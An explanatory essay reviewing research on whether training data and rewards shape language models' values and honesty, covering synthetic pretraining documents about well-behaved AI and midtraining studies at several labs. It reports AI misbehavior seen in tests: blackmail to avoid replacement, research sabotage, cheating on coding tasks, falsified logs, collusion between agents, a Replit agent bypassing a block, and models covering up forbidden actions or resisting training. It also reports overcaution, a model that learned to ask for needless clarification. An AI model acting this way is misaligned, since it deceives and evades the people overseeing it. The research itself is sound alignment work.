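Customers and companies reward results, but Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, wrote moral principles directly into the reward. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by reinforcement learning on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 4 and the other got 0. The prompt called the moves "action1" and "action2" so that the model couldn't rely on descriptions of the game in its pretraining data.

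| Reward | What the model received for each move |
|---|---|
| Game | Its own points |
| Deontological (based on duties) | A penalty for defecting against a player who had just cooperated, otherwise nothing |
| Utilitarian (based on total welfare) | Its own points plus the other player's |
| Combined | Its own points, minus the deontological penalty where it applied |

In the main experiment that Tennant and colleagues report, the opponent played tit for tat, copying the other player's last move. The model learned to defect with the game reward and to cooperate with the utilitarian reward. The deontological reward nearly eliminated defection against a cooperator. The model also came to prefer cooperation in general, although that reward did not depend on how it treated a defector. With the combined reward, the model cooperated about half the time but still avoided defecting against cooperators.

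The game reward didn't even serve the model's own long-run interest. Against tit for tat, constant cooperation earns 3 points a round, while constant defection earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each round after that. The reward counted each round's points separately, which may be why the model learned to take the immediate gain. A sales agent rewarded for each sale could have the same weakness, because its reward wouldn't reflect the customers the agent loses later.

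Tennant and colleagues also trained models on the game reward for 500 rounds of updates, then on a moral reward for another 500. The models became more cooperative, but not as cooperative as those trained on moral rewards throughout. In later tests, the two groups played similarly. This is encouraging for developers who want to correct a selfish agent, though these models had learned to be selfish over a short period and in only one game.

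Some of the moral strategies carried over to other games with similar payoff tables. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that these games are too close to the training game to show that the model learned a general principle, and that both Tennant's and Lu's methods remain tied to games. *Pedagogical Games* ran a harder test, in which a model trained on games with only numbers and no moral language took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings. This happened only when the training games had a group pay into a shared fund and their difficulty suited the model. Two-player games of reciprocity, the type Tennant and colleagues used, had no such effect.

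### The experiment on real records

AI companies now buy real workplace and business records, but no published experiment appears to have trained matched models on sets of these records that differ in honesty. Researchers have tested the central question only with substitutes, such as invented stories, synthetic documents, computed game choices, flawed advice and simulated customers.

The substitutes also don't show whether examples or rewards have more influence. Training on flawed finance and law answers cut honesty scores by more than half, while rewards for sales or for the company's interests had small or unclear effects. But every training example in the finance and law experiments was flawed, while the sales models learned from winning pitches that were nearly all honest. In a fair comparison, models would learn from a similar amount of dishonest conduct under both methods.

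Real records would make it hard to isolate the effect of honesty, because honest and dishonest emails also differ in other ways. People who are hiding something may give fewer details or write more formally. Researchers could address this by taking a single archive and rewriting only the passages in which someone misleads a client, so that the person tells the truth. They could then train one copy of a model on the original archive and another on the edited one, and give both copies the same customer service cases. They would need many cases, because the intervals in the refund experiments extend about 8 points on either side of the estimate, and halving that would take roughly four times as many conversations.

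## Adding documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining

Fine-tuning a model on an edited archive would leave its pretraining unchanged. Researchers who have edited the pretraining corpus have mostly changed the material about AI systems rather than the material about people. Much of this work tests a hypothesis that Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed in March 2025.

The web contains many stories about computers that turn on their makers, and many research papers predicting that AI systems will deceive people or resist being shut down. A model that learns to predict this text learns to expect such behavior from an AI. Post-training then teaches the model that it is an AI, which may make it slightly more likely to behave this way itself. Turner called this hypothesis self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behavior that conflicts with what developers and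 users intend.

Turner himself called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining, since Claude 4 mostly behaves like a helpful assistant rather than like the Terminator. Anthropic takes the hypothesis more seriously. In a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026), it attributes Claude's blackmail in tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil.

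### Four models with different text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis on four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion tokens in midtraining. One model trained on the unfiltered text. For another, a program removed documents that seemed to be about AI and replaced them with repeats of other documents. The remaining two trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

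To measure misalignment, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on essays, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is harmful but would give the AI some advantage, such as more resources or protection from shutdown. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI's own goals while appearing to comply. The researchers told each base model that it was an AI and had it answer with a single letter. They averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt, including both orders of the options.

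The researchers made the synthetic documents from the 2,671 questions that came from essays and podcasts. For each question, other models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation acts well and about as many in which it acts badly. The documents included news articles, lectures, research papers and science fiction, and they explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. The researchers made no documents from the 1,503 textbook questions, so that they could use those questions to test whether the effect extended to other situations.

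The table shows how often each base model chose the harmful action.

| Base model | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing text about AI. Combining the two lowered the rate only a little further, to 4% on both sets of questions. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model was trained on hardly any examples of an AI in a high-stakes situation, whereas the good documents often show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it. This is convenient for developers, because writing new documents is easier than finding every bad one.

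This table gives weaker evidence that bad examples do harm. A model that guessed would choose the harmful action half the time, so 45% and 51% could both come from models that barely understood the questions. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to choose an option because of its position. The filtered model's 31% is harder to explain as guessing, and so are the rates of 67% and 74%, depending on the exact timing, when the researchers concentrated the bad examples near the end of training.

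### How large the dose was

The good documents added 5 billion tokens to pretraining, about 1% of the total. This makes the dose sound smaller than it was, because most web text has nothing to do with AI. The filter removed 46.5 billion tokens, which gives a rough estimate of how much text about AI the corpus already contained. The synthetic share of all text about AI was then:

5 ÷ (46.5 + 5) ≈ 10%

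The real share was probably higher. Tice and colleagues designed the filter to miss as little as possible, so it also removed a lot of unrelated text. For example, it removed any document that contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "dangerous". One removed podcast transcript was mostly an advertisement for a professional networking course. If half of the removed text had nothing to do with AI, the synthetic share would be about 18%.

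The same number of documents about people would make up a much smaller share of the text on their subject. If 30% of a 500-billion-token corpus showed people dealing with one another, 5 billion added tokens about honest sellers and colleagues would be only about 3% of that text, and reaching 10% would take almost 17 billion. A developer might need fewer tokens if the documents covered only a narrow situation, such as selling used cars, but the effect might then be narrow too.

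### What remained after post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They then asked the questions again with a system prompt that told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the questions with matching documents, the unfiltered model chose the harmful action 34% of the time, the filtered model 28%, and the model with good examples 9%.

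The model with bad examples had a rate of 21%, which was better than the unfiltered model's. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to correct in post-training. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models that saw the bad examples only near the end of training had rates of about 42% after the same post-training.

The 25-point gap between the unfiltered model and the one with good examples may also overstate how much the documents would improve a normal commercial model. The researchers ran the same test, with the same system prompt, on two of the Allen Institute's finished models of similar size, which hadn't trained on these documents. Olmo 2 chose the harmful action 8% of the time and Olmo 3 13%. Both had trained on far more text, so ordinary training on a larger scale may achieve much of the same improvement without the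 documents.

Average accuracy on seven standard capability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the documents about well-behaved AI were present throughout training, and to 47% when the researchers added them late. The largest drops were on easy science questions (from 85% to 74%) and everyday physical reasoning (from 66% to 55%). Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so they can't tell how much of this is chance variation between training runs.

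The good documents also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. The researchers fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and all became broadly misaligned. After training on the financial advice, the model trained on the good documents recommended absolute censorship when asked about ruling the world. A company that accidentally fine-tunes a sales assistant on dishonest advice therefore couldn't rely on documents like these for protection.

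The models' misalignment rates stayed close to their post-training levels after harmless fine-tuning on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions.

### Early or late in training

Tice and colleagues also trained versions that got the good documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens after it. These versions started from the unfiltered model, so the researchers didn't have to repeat pretraining. The table shows how often each version chose the harmful action on the questions with matching documents.

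| When the good documents appeared | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Extra tokens at the end | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Base models behaved better when the documents were added only in the last stage of pretraining than when they were included throughout, even with a tenth as many documents. After post-training, the model that had seen the documents throughout did best, but the models that had seen them only in the last stage nearly matched it. Tice and colleagues conclude that developers can add such documents to an existing base model, which is much cheaper than training a new one.

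The comparison doesn't isolate timing, however. The model with documents throughout was trained on eleven times as many synthetic tokens as the other two. In the extra stage, synthetic documents made up half of the text, compared with about 1% in midtraining, so the result in the last row could be due to their higher concentration as much as their later timing.

The result appears to conflict with the argument in *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) that developers should teach values from the first token of training. Aydin and colleagues consider current post-training superficial because it adds values after the model has acquired its knowledge and skills. They propose rewriting the corpus as the experiences of a single "I". This narrator might, for example, read a biography of a scientist who falsified data and reflect on how one lie required more.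 The researchers hope this would make values hard to separate from everything else the model learned, but the essay contains no experiments.

Three of its authors later helped test a version of the idea in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), which inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. Each reflection comments on the preceding text in light of a constitution, a written list of values for the assistant. One model with 3 billion parameters received the reflections throughout training and another received the same reflections only in midtraining, so the paper compares timing more cleanly than Tice and colleagues did.

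The early reflections had a larger effect on the model's values. One test uses dilemmas such as whether an AI should report fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug or hide them so that patients can keep getting it. The model trained on reflections from the start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining version. Its choices ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while those of the midtraining version and the models without reflections favored learning and creativity.

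Adding reflections late worked at least as well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into helping with harmful requests. Adding documents late may therefore work for teaching a model to refuse particular requests but not for teaching it broader values. That would also fit the results from Tice and colleagues, whose documents closely matched the choices in the test.

Two findings weaken the case this makes for an early start. When Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, the gap on the dilemmas was only about 4 points. They take this as a sign that the advantage grows with scale, but two model sizes with one main run each are weak evidence. The advantage on the dilemmas also appeared only when the post-training answers contained similar first-person reflections. With ordinary answers, the values from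 pretraining hardly affected the model's choices on the dilemmas.

A third study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), found no single best time to start adding safety material. It trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on safe text and added rewritten harmful documents and examples of refusals from different points in training. Starting these additions after 20% or 60% of training usually made the models safest with ordinary text generation, but starting immediately was best with a generation method that screens out risky continuations. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary generation, which agrees with the finding that removing bad text does less than adding good examples. The study measured responses to harmful requests, so it is only indirect evidence about honesty.

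### Which documents work

Tice and colleagues also tried fiction about good AI. One set contained 5,219 older stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion. Another had 28,872 stories about a virtuous entity with a newly invented name. Both sets reduced misalignment much less than the main documents did.

One possible reason is that much of the text in stories is plot and scenery. Another is that the main documents resembled the test questions, which Tice and colleagues say may be the primary cause. In that case, the fall from 45% to 9% partly measures how well the model learned the answers to a test. The held-out questions reduce but don't remove this concern, because the same model wrote them in the same format and on the same general subject.

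A smaller experiment tested concern for animals, a value that developers rarely train for. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that associated this concern with competent decisions and with AI assistants. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. On 26 new questions about animals, the first copy scored 77% and the second scored 40%.

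This doesn't show that documents are a better format, because the first copy was trained on 27 times as much text as the second (5.12 million tokens versus 0.19 million). The same Gemini model wrote the documents and graded the answers, so it may have given higher scores to a style that the first copy had learned from the documents. The advantage also nearly disappeared after further fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples, when the scores were 52.2% and 51.7%.

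Two other results are more relevant to human norms. A model trained on documents about animals became more compassionate toward people than a control model trained on documents about urban density. In a separate comparison, documents that described AI assistants as compassionate had a larger effect than documents that praised animal welfare without mentioning AI. The second result suggests that a model learns more readily from text about characters like itself, although the human characters in *Story Imprinting* also influenced assistants.

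A document's wording can matter too. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) wrote pairs of short passages about animals that differed in one feature. For example, one passage calls freeing a trapped animal a "moral duty", and its partner calls it a "protocol". They trained base models on either 100 passages with a feature or 100 without it, using five random seeds. They then compared the probabilities of a pro-welfare answer and an alternative on 50 questions. The table shows how much each feature shifted the average log-probability per token in favor of the pro-welfare answer.

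| Feature of the training text | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging ("may", "possibly") | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that writers should assert a position instead of only describing a scene, but for Mistral, the effects of certainty and emotion words were too small to distinguish from zero. Before any fine-tuning, both base models preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions. Most of the training sets weakened that preference in Llama, so assertive text often preserved an existing view better without strengthening it.

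The explanation is also debatable. One passage in the certainty group describes sensors that have "conclusively confirmed" the presence of a trapped animal, which is a confident statement but not a moral position. The pro-welfare answers in the test tended to have more direct sentences and fewer concessions than the alternatives. Training on confident text could therefore have favored the pro-welfare answers partly because of their style.

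If the finding holds for honesty, a careful case study that describes a deal and leaves the judgment to the reader might teach a model less than a blunt editorial about fraud.

### A choice between a charter and a profit

In most of these tests, a model says what it would do in a dilemma. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used a more commercial task in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, in which a model has to choose one of five ships for a trade route. It can take the cheapest crew or follow a charter with seven rules, which usually costs about one and a half times as much.

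The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. After some general post-training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 choices in which the cheapest crew also satisfied the charter, so the examples didn't show whether the choice was based on cost or the charter. When cost and the charter later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A version trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Documents can therefore determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples.

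A small number of conflicting examples undid most of this effect. When 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) favored profit over the charter, the share of choices that followed the charter fell from 90% to 13%. In conversation, the model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. A company could easily introduce this many conflicting examples by accident, for instance by fine-tuning a purchasing agent on past orders in which a few buyers ignored the ethics policy to save money.

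Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach rules that post-training never demonstrates. They fine-tuned models on examples covering five of the seven rules, then tested compliance with the other two. Documents about the charter raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gain shrank when the researchers used general descriptions of models that follow the two rules instead of documents that showed a model applying them.

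Apart from the contrast between asserting and describing, confident statements that a model obeys a rule may still teach less than examples of it applying the rule. The documents that Tice and colleagues used did both, showing an AI making a choice and giving its reasons.

The effect also depended on the type of post-training. In a smaller Gemma model that answered without written reasoning, charter documents increased charter-following by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, and they tested only small models on single questions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines larger models and realistic tasks.

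### From AI characters to people

None of the pretraining experiments varied how honestly people treat one another in the training text. Tice and colleagues changed only text about AI, which seems to have had a limited effect on the model's general character. Examples of well-behaved AI lowered the base model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of these differences. Stories in which an AI declines to seize power also offer little guidance for ordinary honesty, such as telling a customer about a late delivery.

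The method would work for human conduct, though. Researchers could run the comparison with the evasive sellers by adding several billion tokens about either honest or evasive sellers to the same web text. The tests should use businesses that don't appear in the added documents, and questions written by people who haven't read those documents. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models at about $35,000. Three runs on each of the two corpora would cost around $210,000, and would show whether models trained on different corpora differ more than models trained on the same one.

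## Whether the effects last in large commercial models

Commercial models get much more post-training than the small models in most of those experiments, including long reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether good documents still help after such training. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each tested related methods on their own models, again mostly with text about AI systems rather than people.

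### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

OpenAI published its test in March 2026. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. They trained the first on 230,000 of the documents from Tice and colleagues (about 340 million tokens) in which an AI behaves well. They trained the second on the same number of documents in which an AI behaves badly. In one of these, an AI that checks another AI's code notices a security flaw and doesn't report it. The third version skipped this training step.

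All three versions then received the same fine-tuning on examples and the same reinforcement learning on math, coding and reasoning problems with checkable answers. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect. The finished versions scored about equally on science and programming tests, so ability is unlikely to explain any difference in their behavior.

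The table compares the versions trained on good and bad examples.

| Test | Which version behaved better |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions that match the documents | Good examples |
| Multiple-choice questions from a safety textbook | Good examples, by less |
| Following OpenAI's published rules for its models | Similar |
| Deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT use | Similar |
| Harmful advice, false statements and insecure code | Similar |
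| Removing safety checks to meet a goal | Similar |
| Questions about the model's own goals | Similar |
| Difficult trade-offs that affect people's well-being | Bad examples |
| Blackmailing someone to avoid replacement | Good examples |
| Tasks for agents, on average | No significant difference |

The documents clearly affected the multiple-choice answers, but the gaps were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found, and all three versions scored much higher. The effect mostly disappeared in conversations and agent tasks. The agent tasks included coding problems with impossible requirements, which a model could pass only by cheating. Good examples gave the best results on tests of falsified logs and collusion between agents, but the worst on a test of checking a long document.

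The ChatGPT conversations are the most relevant test of honesty. The researchers chose conversations that reliably led models to deceive, had each version write the next reply, and used another model to look for deception in that version's reasoning. Stories about honest and dishonest AI systems made little difference on this test, even though the documents often dealt with deception.

Both versions trained with the documents did at least as well on every conversation test as the version trained without them. If the model had simply copied the AI characters in the documents, the bad examples should have made it worse. OpenAI has no firm explanation. One hypothesis is that any text about misbehaving AI makes the subject more prominent to the model, which then needs fewer examples to learn good behavior during reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the small model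 that was given bad examples throughout training.

OpenAI calls these results preliminary. The researchers tried only one kind of document, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. Adding the documents earlier in training might have had a more lasting effect. Some of the improvement could also come from models recognising that they are in a test. With one run per version, small differences could easily be due to chance. Commercial models normally get safety training too, and the experiment can't show how the documents would interact with it.

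### Teaching Claude reasons for its choices

Outside the multiple-choice questions, good examples helped OpenAI's model on only a few tests, one of which was blackmail. Blackmail is also a central test in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026), an Anthropic report with more positive results.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional workplaces mainly because of a gap in their safety training, rather than because training had accidentally rewarded such behavior. The safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, but in the test Claude worked alone with email and other tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned about AI characters in pretraining. This explanation is consistent with a test about sabotaging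 cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on several sets of example conversations. The table shows how often it misbehaved on average in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Example conversations | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
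| Claude resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Claude resists and reasons about its ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The first set of examples closely resembled the test, and Claude behaved well in all of them, but training on them helped only a little. The researchers gave Claude temporary instructions about honesty and respect for rules while it wrote the examples, to get answers with more ethical reasoning, and removed them before training.

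The advice conversations were the most efficient. In these, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and Claude helped the user think it through. Claude wrote the answers and revised them against the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Without that revision, the misbehavior rate was 19%, so the quality of the answers mattered a great deal, and conversations about ethics weren't enough by themselves.

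These conversations are also closer to human norms than stories about AI are, because a person faces the dilemma. Training Claude to give good advice about someone else's conduct improved its own conduct, even though it never had to resist a temptation in the examples. The conversations are still a poor substitute for human records, because the answers come from an AI assistant deliberately applying a list of principles, whereas an email archive mostly shows people acting without explaining their ethics.

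In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. After fine-tuning on a small set of general conversations, it committed blackmail 19% of the time, compared with 65% for a version without the documents. (This experiment measured blackmail alone in a model with little post-training, so the 65% isn't comparable with the 22% above.)

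Roughly 12,000 of the stories described the thoughts and actions of a character with good mental health, who might set boundaries or stay calm in a difficult conversation. The stories weren't about blackmail, but adding them to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological skills were necessary or whether any stories about kind AI systems would have worked.

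The improvement from the documents lasted through reinforcement learning in a smaller Claude model. This was an easier test of persistence than OpenAI's, because Anthropic used tasks designed to make the model less harmful, while OpenAI used tasks that rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its tasks reward cheating. The same caution would apply to an agent rewarded for sales.

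The amount of training text alone probably doesn't explain why Anthropic's results look better. Kutasov and colleagues saw a significant improvement after only 14 million tokens of stories, a small fraction of what OpenAI used. But their documents described Claude's character in detail, they used different post-training afterward, and they measured success mainly on temptations like blackmail. The two companies' results on blackmail agree.

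Anthropic has since been more cautious about how broadly such training affects behavior. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote for the company's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

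The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues themselves found that training on scenarios like the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. They reported the methods that generalised best and checked them on a limited range of situations. A company that uses Claude as a purchasing agent therefore can't infer from a low blackmail rate that Claude will be honest with suppliers.

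### Traits that Gemini could state but not show

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted Anthropic's methods for Gemini 3 Flash in June 2026. The team listed positive traits and created two kinds of training data from the list. For midtraining, it generated forum threads, blog posts, emails and research papers that described Gemini as having the traits. For fine-tuning, it had the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro write conversations in which the assistant acted on those traits.

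The tests differed from the training data. In one, Gemini played a therapist whose client tried to get it to endorse a delusion. Gemini had strong incentives in another to break a constraint to reach a target. It faced either a threat to its autonomy or a conflicting goal in a version of the fictional workplace test. In the last, an auditor model tried for five turns to make Gemini violate a trait, adapting its approach to Gemini's responses.

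The example conversations improved behavior on all four tests, with effects ranging from mild to significant. Midtraining helped on most of the tests and often added to the conversations' effect. Neither seemed to make the model noticeably less capable.

Midtraining was much better at teaching Gemini to name the traits than to act on them. The researchers asked open questions such as "What are three important values?" and scored how well the answers matched their list. Midtrained models did well on these questions before they did well on the behavioral tests. The earliest midtrained models could recall the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation, so the gap between knowing a norm and acting on it also appeared in a commercial model whose developers were trying to close it.

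Kutasov and colleagues found a closer connection in Claude. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. Even so, Claude answered differently when asked what it thought than when asked what Claude thinks, so it hadn't fully adopted the character in the documents as its own.

Google DeepMind's team spent weeks on midtraining without a positive result, often because the models lost other abilities. Some failures were hard to interpret because a model that took no harmful action might have refused, or it might have lost the ability to use its tools. Starting from a pretrained model instead of a finished assistant seemed to help, since a pretrained model has no chat skills for the documents to erase.

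The successful documents also had more carefully planned plots. Before writing each one, the team decided which trait to show, what action would show it and how the reader would learn the reason for the action. The most effective list of traits explained how to weigh the traits against one another and when not to follow them. The team didn't test these changes separately, so they are more useful as practical advice than as evidence of what caused the success.

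Early on, the researchers wrote examples in which Gemini asked for clarification of vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Adding many stories in which sellers confess to defects, in order to teach honesty, might similarly teach an assistant to look for something to confess in every sale. The set would also need ordinary sales in which the seller has nothing to disclose.

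Deleting such a pattern from the data only partly removed it from the model. For example, many of the conversations opened by validating the user's feelings. After the researchers removed those conversations and trained again, the share of the model's answers that opened this way fell only from 26% to 20%.

### Removing bad examples and replacing them

Another June 2026 post, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning), investigates this problem for more serious behavior. Gemini models had three unwanted traits: they expressed negative emotion when users repeatedly told them they were wrong, they doubted that the year was 2026, and they committed blackmail in a contrived test.

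The researchers took the base model of Gemini 3 Flash and 10,000 prompts from the post-training data of Olmo 3. They fine-tuned one copy on answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro and another on the original answers, which came from two other companies' models. The copy trained on Gemini's answers doubted the date and committed blackmail, but these traits largely disappeared in the other copy. Answers from two more non-Gemini models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, supported the same conclusion.

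The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. For blackmail, they picked out the 540 prompts for which either set of answers involved role-play. For doubts about the date, they used the 734 prompts for which either set mentioned a date. They tried three changes:

- Using Gemini's answers for only these prompts, and Olmo's for the rest, was enough to produce the trait.
- Using Olmo's answers for only these prompts, and Gemini's for the rest, removed it.
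- Deleting these prompts, and keeping Gemini's answers for the rest, had almost no effect.

One explanation is that the remaining answers still imply the same character. An invented calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that a character who would commit blackmail is 0.1% more likely than one who wouldn't to write each of the other 9,460 answers. If the answers count as independent evidence, these alone multiply the odds in favor of the blackmailer by about 13,000, so deleting the 540 role-play answers doesn't help. Now suppose that the blackmailer is 2% less likely to write each of 540 replacements. The combined evidence then favors the other character by about 4 to 1:

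1.001⁹⁴⁶⁰ × 0.98⁵⁴⁰ ≈ 0.23

A more ordinary explanation is that the filter misses mild versions of the behavior and the model generalises from those. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had different starting weights, which is evidence against subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from unrelated text written by another model with the same starting weights.

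A model can have a low blackmail rate because it fails to notice the opportunity. The copy trained on Olmo's answers noticed it slightly less often, but it also had the lowest rate of blackmail when it did notice, so inattention doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Negative emotion, by contrast, hardly depended on which model wrote the answers, but it fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts.

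If the same thing happens with workplace records, deleting every email in which an account manager misleads a client may not remove the manager's influence, because the other emails still come from the same person. Rewriting the misleading passages so that the manager tells the truth might work better. This extrapolates considerably from Google DeepMind's study, which looked at answers that AI models wrote for fine-tuning, not human text in pretraining. Deletion can also sometimes help. When Tice and colleagues removed text about AI from pretraining, their base model chose harmful actions less often.

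### How much pretraining matters

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about the future of AI, argues that pretraining is only "a minority influence" on a model's values. Claude, for example, appears to share its developer's interest in animal welfare, although most people who write on the internet care less about it. The group also attributes most unintended behavior, such as sycophancy, to what post-training rewarded.

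The group expects the influence of pretraining to shrink further as companies do more reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, which could teach models to value success and treat everything else as an obstacle. Its example is a coding agent at the software company Replit that edited a file despite instructions not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get around the block and then tried to persuade users to make the change. The group cites a projection that reasoning training would grow from between 1% and 10% of computing power to half by 2026, but acknowledges that no formal argument connects a training stage's share of computing power with how much it shapes a model's values.

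It also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on fake documents describing Claude as a habitual cheat. Claude then cheated more on a difficult task. Some of the effect remained after training that taught it only how to format its answers, but every kind of post-training that addressed its behavior sharply reduced the cheating.

OpenAI's results support this position, because reinforcement learning changed the model's behavior in conversations and agent tasks more than the documents did. The experiment with Olmo's answers also supports it, because the same pretrained Gemini model stopped committing blackmail when only its fine-tuning examples were changed. The claim about sycophancy is less well supported, because most of the open models Huang and Cai studied already gave in to users before post-training.

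One of the readers who objected to the essay argued that a model falls back on characters from pretraining in situations that post-training didn't cover. On this view, post-training might make an assistant sycophantic, while pretraining determines what else a sycophantic character tends to do, such as encouraging someone's delusions. AI Futures Project agreed that this made sense but suspected that a model that encourages delusions is mostly telling users what they want to hear.

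Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of Claude's blackmail is close to this objection, and their documents reduced blackmail without demonstrating how to resist it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents about different specifications, which are developers' statements of how their models should behave, and then fine-tuned the models identically. The models could still end up with different values. The charter documents that Baines and colleagues used had a similar effect.

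Starting tendencies may also limit what reinforcement learning can achieve. Suppose that a sales agent admits a delay to a client in 0.1% of its attempts. In 500 attempts, there is about a 61% chance that it never does so, which leaves nothing for the training to reward. An agent that starts at 10% would admit the delay about 50 times. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average push toward a behavior with probability p depends on p itself, while the push from a written example doesn't need the behavior to occur:

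average push from rewards ∝ p × (1 − p)

push from an example ∝ 1 − p

Training with rewards pushes a model toward a behavior about 90 times more strongly if the model already shows that behavior 10% of the time than if it shows it 0.1% of the time, while the push from training on examples is roughly the same in both cases. Developers can therefore overcome an unhelpful starting tendency by writing examples of the behavior they want, if they think of the situation. The starting tendency matters most in situations nobody wrote examples for, and an agent in business will meet many of these.

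Some readers worried that a capable model might resist training more deliberately, by behaving well to protect goals it learned earlier or by not trying the actions that training would reward. AI Futures Project replied that to do this, a model would need to be able to pursue goals strategically by the end of pretraining. The group expects models to learn this ability mostly during reinforcement learning, which would largely replace the earlier goals, though it conceded that there could be complications.

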